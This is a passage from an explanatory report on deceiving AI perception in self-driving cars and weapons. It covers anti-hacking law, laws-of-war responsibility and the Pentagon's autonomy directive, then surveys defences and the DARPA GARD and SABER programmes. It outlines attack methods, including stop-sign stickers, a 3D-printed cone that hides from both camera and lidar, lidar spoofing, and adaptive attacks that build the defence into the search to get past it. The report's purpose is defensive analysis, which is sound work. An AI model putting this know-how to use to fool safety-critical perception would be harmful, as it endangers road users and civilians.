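Gao, whose work was supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, argues that regulation focuses on the vehicle and its components and overlooks deception from outside. That claim is a little too broad, because Regulation 155 requires forensic capability. But the regulation covers cyberattacks, and it is unclear whether a sticker counts as one. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents but leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle legislation.

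The records kept under these rules would usually show an investigator that the taxi was driving itself and did not brake, but outside California they would rarely be enough to show why.

### Is a deceptive sign a hack?

In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, and four colleagues concluded that the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, gives no clear answer to the title's question. Three of the colleagues had worked on the stop-sign stickers.

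Much of the Act concerns people who access a computer without permission. These provisions are a poor fit for someone who puts a sticker on a sign, because that person never accesses the car's computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also limited the Act's ban on exceeding authorised access to cases where users enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

Another provision covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. The Act defines damage to include harm to the integrity of a system. A prosecutor could argue that the sticker sends information to the camera and corrupts the car's picture of the road. A defence lawyer could reply that light reflected from a sign is not a transmission, and that the car's software remains intact. Crafted packets fit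 the provision more easily because the sender clearly transmits information to a computer.

Calo and colleagues worried that a narrow reading of the law could exclude harmful deceptions and give companies less reason to guard against them. They also worried that a broad reading could threaten researchers who test cars for weaknesses, or people who wear make-up to avoid facial recognition.

In July 2022, CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held a workshop on these questions. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports that most participants saw no need at the time to amend anti-hacking laws for attacks on AI. Participants were generally cautious about sweeping legal changes, partly because so many attacks had taken place only in laboratories. They also found it hard to separate attacks from neutral behaviour, such as wearing sunglasses that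 happen to confuse facial recognition.

For an altered stop sign, the answer may matter little in practice, because tampering with a traffic sign is already an offence across the United States, and someone who causes a death that way could face a homicide charge. The answer matters more for a logo on the attacker's own wall or a pattern on a T-shirt, because displaying it may break no other law.

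The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defect when someone else, such as an attacker, also contributed to the harm. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. An injured passenger might therefore win compensation even if nobody can fully explain the model's error.

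### When deceiving a weapon becomes an attack

Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, notes that camouflage, smokescreens and jamming are generally lawful ruses in war, and that they don't relieve the attacking side of its duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and take precautions. But a hacker who takes control of an enemy weapon and fires it becomes the attacker and takes on those duties.

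Someone who makes a pattern that misleads a weapon's vision model doesn't control the weapon but may influence whom it hits. Kwik warns that each side could accuse the other of being the attacker, leaving nobody responsible for the civilians harmed.

He proposes a test of whether the person could foresee harmful consequences from using the pattern. The result determines whether using the pattern is itself an attack, and whether the main duty to take precautions stays with the side that launched the weapon or passes to the side that deceived it.

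If a pattern only makes a drone overlook a missile launcher, and no harm to others was foreseeable, the pattern is an ordinary countermeasure and the drone's users remain responsible for whatever the drone hits. Kwik describes a case at the other extreme, in which an army makes enemy weapons classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, to draw fire away from its soldiers and toward shoppers. That army can hardly claim that the deaths were unforeseeable, so the main responsibility would pass to it.

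Responsibility is harder to assign when a misled weapon goes on to attack something else. Suppose a pattern hides a tank, and the drone picks a nearby farmhouse as its next target. An army that had captured and tested the same type of drone might have predicted this, but one that had guessed at a pattern probably could not. Printed patterns often behave differently on unfamiliar models, so armies will often be honestly unsure what will happen. If responsibility depended only on what the army actually knew, it would have a reason not to find out. Judging it by what a reasonable commander should have foreseen would weaken that incentive.

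Kwik limits his analysis to adversarial inputs and poisoned training data. It seems reasonable to extend his test to a false aircraft sent over a data link, because the sender may also foresee where the weapon will fire. In either case, a court would need evidence of what the deceiver expected and what the weapon perceived, and the latter may not survive the strike.

### The US directive and the UN talks

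The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons covers the side that launches the weapon. The 25 January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It calls for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and for retesting after a system changes. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. An update ordered in June 2026 was due by early September.

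The directive's 2023 text lists spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the possible causes of failure. So under a test like Kwik's, US commanders could not easily claim that deception in general was unforeseeable, even if a particular trick surprised them. But the directive does not specify which sensor data or model version the military must preserve after a strike.

No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to work toward an accord by 2028. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the compromise leaves open whether any rules will be legally binding. The chair, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, called the agreement a "concrete result", while Human Rights Watch accused the states of putting off the problem.

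About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal treaty negotiations, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped would begin in 2026. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, the proposal failed because the convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a new measure. Until states agree on more specific rules, responsibility for a deceived weapon depends on the general laws of war and each country's own rules.

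## Defences and how far they hold

Engineers can stop a deceptive sticker or message at several points between the sensor and the brakes or launcher. They can make the model harder to fool, check its output against other evidence, verify who sent a message, or have a person approve the final action. None of these stops every attack, and some published defences fail against attacks designed to defeat them.

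### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, engineers train the network on attacked images as well as, or instead of, ordinary ones. The goal is to solve this problem:

> choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over training images x with labels y, of: the largest error L(f(x + δ), y) that any change δ of size up to ε can cause

Here f is the network with weights θ. Mathematicians call this a min-max problem, because the attacker picks δ to make the error as large as possible while the engineer picks θ to make that worst error as small as possible. In practice, a program uses the gradient to find a damaging change to each image in a batch, adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed images, and then repeats the attack on the updated network.

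Adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it. No program can find the worst alteration for a large network, so the training uses the worst one found in a few steps. With ten steps, training takes about 11 times as much computing as usual, but the finished network runs at normal speed.

Adversarially trained models make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 such models. The most robust model for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, labelled 78.8 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91.0 percent for the best ordinary model. Under a strong digital attack that could change every pixel by up to 1.6 percent of the brightness range, the robust model labelled 62.1 percent correctly. An ordinary network usually scores close to zero under such an attack.

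Part of the gap in ordinary accuracy is due to the two models' different designs. Bunzel compared adversarially trained ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same design and found that the training lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on average. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so later ones may do better.

These figures are little guide to how well the models resist stickers, because the models trained against tiny changes across the whole image, while a sticker can change a small area by any amount. Engineers can train models on stickers instead, but they have to guess which kinds an attacker will use. Retraining can also make other errors more common, as Ahsan and Liu found with their traffic detectors. Musser and colleagues therefore expect some developers to keep using a model with a known weakness and try to limit the damage by other means.

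### Finding and removing the patch

Another approach cleans up the image before passing it to the unmodified network. A separate program looks for areas that resemble an adversarial patch, such as a block of unusually busy texture, and blacks them out or smooths them.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 published defences, nine of which work roughly this way. It used 94 patches, most meant to hide people from a detector, and scored how well the detectors still found people on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows three of the defences.

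| Defence | Average score under attack | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – |
| SAC | 60.9 | 44 milliseconds |
| PAD | 76.1 | About 30 seconds |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 71 milliseconds |

A camera that takes 20 images a second leaves 50 milliseconds to process each one. On the researchers' computers, PAD was hundreds of times too slow, and even NutNet was slightly too slow. Faster hardware might bring NutNet within the limit.

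The defences helped much less against patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog. With one such patch, the detectors scored 73.5 without a defence and 80.5 with NutNet. But this patch also did less harm when there was no defence, so an attacker who uses such a patch to evade these defences has to accept a weaker attack.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them at distances of up to 9 metres. Defences that had worked on digital images generally worked on these photographs too, except for PAD, which often mistook people for patches and removed them from the image. In a car, that error would hide pedestrians from the detection system, which is what an attacker would be trying to do.

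### A guarantee against any small patch

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size, whatever its pattern and position, can change the model's answer for a particular image. The best-known one, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the image with blank squares called masks. The masks overlap so that, wherever a patch within the size limit is placed, at least one mask hides it completely.

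The program runs the network once with each mask. If every mask gives the same answer, it accepts that answer. Otherwise, for each mask whose answer differs from the majority, it keeps that mask in place and adds every other mask in turn. If one of these differing answers never changes, the program accepts it. If they all change, it accepts the majority answer.

The proof applies to images that the network labels correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks before anyone adds a patch. If an attacker then adds a patch to such an image, one mask hides it completely, so the network gives the right label under that mask, whichever second mask the program adds. If another mask leads to a wrong label, the program rejects that label in the second round, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the right label. The program therefore always ends with the right label.

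Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested a masking defence on 2,000 images of German road signs, with a patch covering 2.4 percent of the image. They applied 36 masks singly and in all 630 possible pairs, making 666 tests for each image. With an ordinary network, hardly any image passed them all. Speed limit signs differ mainly in their digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits.

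The researchers then trained the network on signs partly covered by the same masks, so it learned to use whatever remained visible. The table shows the results for their larger network.

| Share of signs | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no patch, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Correct, no patch, with defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Correct, with patch, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
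| Correct, with patch and defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Guaranteed correct against any such patch | 4.8% | 60.0% |

The 85.7 percent accuracy was measured against patches designed to fool the network without its defence, so an attacker who planned for the masks might lower it. The 60 percent holds against any attacker who stays within the size limit, but it is a statistic about test images. A car on the road can't tell whether the sign in front of it is one of the 60 percent, because the check requires the unpatched image and the right label.

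The guarantee also fails if the patch is larger or if there are two patches, and Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign had several separate stickers. The defence was tested only against digital patches, on images that already showed a sign.

The defence is also slow. An ordinary image needs 36 runs of the network if the answers agree, but a patch that causes disagreement can raise that to 666. If each run took a millisecond and they ran one after another, a car at 30 mph would travel about 9 metres during the 666 runs.

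*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result with a single round of masking. On ImageNet, it certifies 75.5 percent of images against a patch covering 2 percent of the image, compared with 62.1 percent for PatchCleanser. Exactly six masks cover each possible patch position. If the predictions for the masked images disagree, the program picks a label that appears exactly six times. Otherwise, it picks the majority label.

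This rule may not support the guarantee. The method needs 1,176 masks in this setting, according to the paper's formula. If a patch made the network give the same wrong answer under 1,169 of them, the right label would appear only seven times, six from the masks that hide the patch and one from another mask. The program would then choose the wrong majority label. It's unclear whether a real patch could do this, but a proof has to rule it out. With this many masks, one round also may not be faster than PatchCleanser's two.

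### Checks against maps and motion

The car can also check whether the model's output is plausible. For example, a stored map that lists a limit of 35 mph would expose a false reading of 85. But maps go out of date, and temporary signs at roadworks are supposed to override them. A car that always obeys the lower of the two limits is safe from false high limits but will slow down for any false low one.

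Motion gives the car another check. As it approaches an object, the object's image grows, and the rate of growth reveals the distance. If the image doubles in width from 25 to 50 pixels while the car travels 15 metres, the object was 30 metres away and is now 15. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, its real width is:

> 50 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.75 metres

A size check can catch a stop sign pictured on a T-shirt, which would be much too small, or one on a billboard, which would probably be too large. It does nothing about stickers on a real sign, which has the right size and stands in the right place. Checks that rely on earlier frames can also help the attacker, as when a car that memorises signs goes on obeying a false one.

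### Two sensors and one object

A second kind of sensor seems to offer much stronger protection. The chance that a camera and a lidar both miss an object is:

> P(both fail) = P(camera fails) × P(lidar fails when the camera has failed)

If a camera and a lidar each fail 1 percent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 percent of the time. If whatever fools the camera also fools the lidar nine times out of ten, they fail together 0.9 percent of the time, which is 90 times as often. An attacker also raises the 1 percent failure rate itself, because that rate is an average over ordinary objects and the attacker's object is designed to be missed.

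Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, built an object to evade both sensors. They changed its shape because shape affects both sensors, whereas a sticker would change its colours but barely affect the reflected laser pulses. They started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved points on its surface until the software detected it with neither sensor. The result looked like a slightly worn or broken cone.

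The white-box attack targeted the fusion software, which combines the sensors' data, in Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. In digital tests on 100 recorded road scenes for each of three objects, it succeeded more than 91 percent of the time. Objects designed for one fusion program worked on another about 75 percent of the time.

The team also 3D-printed the objects. A lidar on a real vehicle failed to detect one of them in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene with both sensors, the object escaped detection at 85 to 90 percent of the 20 positions tested. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

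No full-size car drove at the cone with both sensors running, and production software may differ from Apollo's 2021 version. A separate emergency brake that uses radar might also stop the car. Cao and colleagues doubted this would be enough, citing tests in which such brakes in popular cars failed to prevent 60 percent of crashes. *Safety in Embodied AI*, however, describes a 2024 attack in which a single object fooled radar as well as camera and lidar.

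An attacker may not need to fool both the camera and the lidar. In the "frustum attack", false laser reflections make an object appear in the same direction as a real one but at the wrong distance. The camera image shows something in that direction and gives only a poor estimate of distance, so it does not conflict with the lidar data. According to *Safety in Embodied AI*, the attack compromised all eight perception programs tested, including those that combined camera and lidar.

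Sensors also disagree when nobody is attacking them. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, examined about 400,000 objects in three collections of driving data and found that 16.8 percent of traffic cones were detected only by the camera. For those cones, the lidar would be no help if an attack fooled the camera. Fusion software often learns how far to trust each sensor, and the researchers point out that nobody can audit the resulting weights.

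Engineers still have to decide what the car does when its sensors disagree. Suppose a car has two sensors, and each independently misses 1 percent of real objects and reports a false one 1 percent of the time. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an object, it misses only 0.01 percent of real objects but brakes for nothing almost 2 percent of the time. If it brakes only when both report one, it misses almost 2 percent of real objects but brakes for nothing only 0.01 percent of the time. Braking on either sensor's report therefore makes hiding attacks harder but appearing attacks easier, and requiring both reports has the opposite effect.

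Adding a sensor still makes the attacker's work harder, as RAND found for patterns meant to hide vehicles from aircraft. A printed patch is cheap and needs no knowledge of lidar, while the altered cone required a 3D printer and a copy of the fusion software. But Khan and colleagues note a lack of defences that check whether the sensors' data are consistent.

### Proving who sent a message

The basic defence against false messages from other machines is authentication. In the simplest form, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses a mathematical function to compute a short tag from the message and the key, and sends the tag with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key cannot forge a valid message or alter a real one undetected. Including a time or counter in the message lets the receiver reject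 a recorded copy that an attacker sends later.

With a shared key, any member of the group can forge messages from any other, so an enemy who captures one radio can impersonate any machine on the network. Digital signatures avoid this because each machine signs with a private key that only it holds, and the others check the signature with a matching public key. Administrators can then shut out a captured machine without changing everyone else's keys.

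Signatures take up space and computing time. An airliner's ADS-B message is 112 bits long and a common type of signature is 512 bits, so aviation authorities cannot stop false aircraft simply by adding signatures to these messages. Standards for messages between cars do include signatures, but a car that hears ten messages a second from each of 100 neighbours must check 1,000 signatures a second.

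A valid signature shows that a message came from a machine holding a particular key and that nobody changed it on the way, but it doesn't show that the message is true. The attacker in the tests of data shared between cars had valid credentials, and even a car that nobody has hacked can send a false report. If a printed pattern makes the car detect a pedestrian who isn't there, it will sign and send that report, and every car nearby will accept the signature.

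### Comparing one source with another

The receiver therefore also has to compare the content with something the sender does not control. Physics provides one such test for radio messages. Suppose an aircraft claims to be on the line between two ground stations, 10 kilometres from one and 50 from the other. Radio waves travel about 300,000 kilometres a second, so its signal should reach the nearer station earlier by:

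> (50 − 10) / 300,000 seconds ≈ 133 microseconds

If a message reports a position closer to one station than the other, but the signal reaches both at the same moment, the transmitter is somewhere else. An attacker on the ground can write any position into the message but cannot easily change how long the signal takes to reach each station. This test needs several receivers with accurate clocks, and it fails if the attacker inserts the report directly into a data feed, as someone may have done with the false warships.

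A missing radar echo can also expose a false aircraft, though it means little if a hill blocks the radar's view.

Counting how many stations report an aircraft is a risky way to confirm that it is there. Three matching reports are good evidence if each station detected the aircraft separately. If two stations are only repeating what the third told them, their reports add no evidence, and an air-defence battery that counts three sources will be too confident. An attacker with several valid identities can also send enough false reports to outnumber the honest ones.

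Every comparison needs some tolerance, because readings from uncompromised sensors never match exactly. An attacker can stay within that tolerance, as Zhang, Zhang and Mao did when they shifted the reported positions of cars by half a metre per frame and evaded most of the map comparisons. A tighter tolerance would catch more of these shifts but also reject more genuine reports.

### A person's approval

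A person who has to approve an action may notice what the software missed. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles and partly because a second source, ground radar, showed nothing. He was right, and sunlight on clouds had probably triggered the satellite warning.

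People who must approve an attack often have limited information and little time. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* had about seven minutes between an Iranian airliner's take-off and the decision to fire on it, while also fighting small boats. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported it descending toward them. All 290 people aboard the airliner died. The Navy's investigation judged that stress and the crew's expectation of an attack had probably caused the misreading. So under time pressure, people can approve a mistaken attack even when the machine's data are correct.

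The opposite problem is that people can trust automation too much. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid on the same events. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions about 65 percent of the time, although accurate gauges in front of them showed the error.

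Trained officers may behave differently from students in a laboratory, and training can help. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a computer or a person. They found that people with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on it too much, and that the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

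Professional operators can lose attention too. After the Uber crash in Tempe, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the test car's operator had been looking at her phone. The board described this as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

Human approval protects more against false targets when the operator can check the weapon's track against another source, such as a camera or a call to another unit, and has time to do so. An air-defence battery may lack both a second source and the time to use one when a missile is a minute away.

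### Testing by someone who knows the defence

Researchers often test a new defence with attacks that existed before it. This shows how it copes with attackers who have never heard of it. An adaptive attack includes the defence in the attacker's search, which then minimises:

> error in fooling the model + μ × chance that the defence notices

The weight μ sets how heavily the attacker prioritises evading the defence. If the defence looks for busy texture, for example, the search produces a smoother patch.

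Zheng and colleagues tested several patch-removal defences in this way. The attack easily bypassed SAC, the fastest of them, and smoother patches got past LGS. The attack had little effect on PAD, which the researchers attribute to PAD's large and complex model making it hard for an attacker to compute useful gradients.

That explanation should be treated with caution, because earlier defences seemed strong for the same reason. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them worked largely by making the gradient useless to an attacker. The researchers replaced the missing gradients with approximations. Where a defence used randomness, they averaged over many runs, much as expectation over transformation averages over viewpoints. They defeated six of the seven defences completely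 and one partly.

Testing had improved by 2020, but not enough. Florian Tramèr and three colleagues, including Carlini, examined 13 defences from leading conferences and found a way around all of them, although most of the designers had run their own adaptive tests. The designers had often tried only one kind of adaptive attack, or a more complicated one than they needed.

These were defences of image classifiers against digital changes, so the results don't show that every defence in a car or weapon will fail. But they do show that a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, since the tester may not have tried hard enough. A sound proof avoids this problem for changes up to the size it covers. This is the main attraction of certified defences, despite their lower scores. Zheng and colleagues found that two certified defences for object detectors scored about 70 against a single patch, while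 the best uncertified ones scored about 87.

Whole systems need the same kind of testing. A car that checks its camera against a map should be tested by someone who knows what is on the map, and the crew of a weapon that requires human approval should face unexpected false alarms during exercises.

### DARPA's programmes

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run two programmes on the deception of military AI. DARPA (2019) announced the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), citing the stop sign misread as a 45 mph limit. The programme sought defences against broad classes of attack, because existing ones handled only specific attacks known in advance.

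GARD's main public products are testing tools. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a testbed in which researchers test their defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported in March that the agency had handed GARD's defensive technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The transfer shows that the Pentagon wanted the tools, but it doesn't show how well any weapon resists deception.

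The second programme, DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to assess the risks these attacks pose to AI on the battlefield. According to its web page, *SABER*, those risks "remain largely unknown" and nobody has practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings. SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years.

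The plan addresses several of the weaknesses described above. The red team must consider effects on more than one sensor, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The ground vehicle carries cameras and lidar, and the drone carries colour and thermal cameras. The team will also receive different amounts of information about its targets, which should show how much an attacker gains from inside knowledge. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said that testers had focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also target the sensors, the data links or the surroundings.

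SIGNAL Media describes a schedule of about two years for SABER, with four months of planning, nine months of exercises on ground vehicles, nine on drones, and a final stage for writing up the lessons. In February 2026, Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems. If the work began around then, the ground-vehicle exercises would run into 2027. DARPA does not appear to have published any exercise results by late 2026, and it may keep the most useful ones secret, since a list of attacks that worked would also help an enemy.
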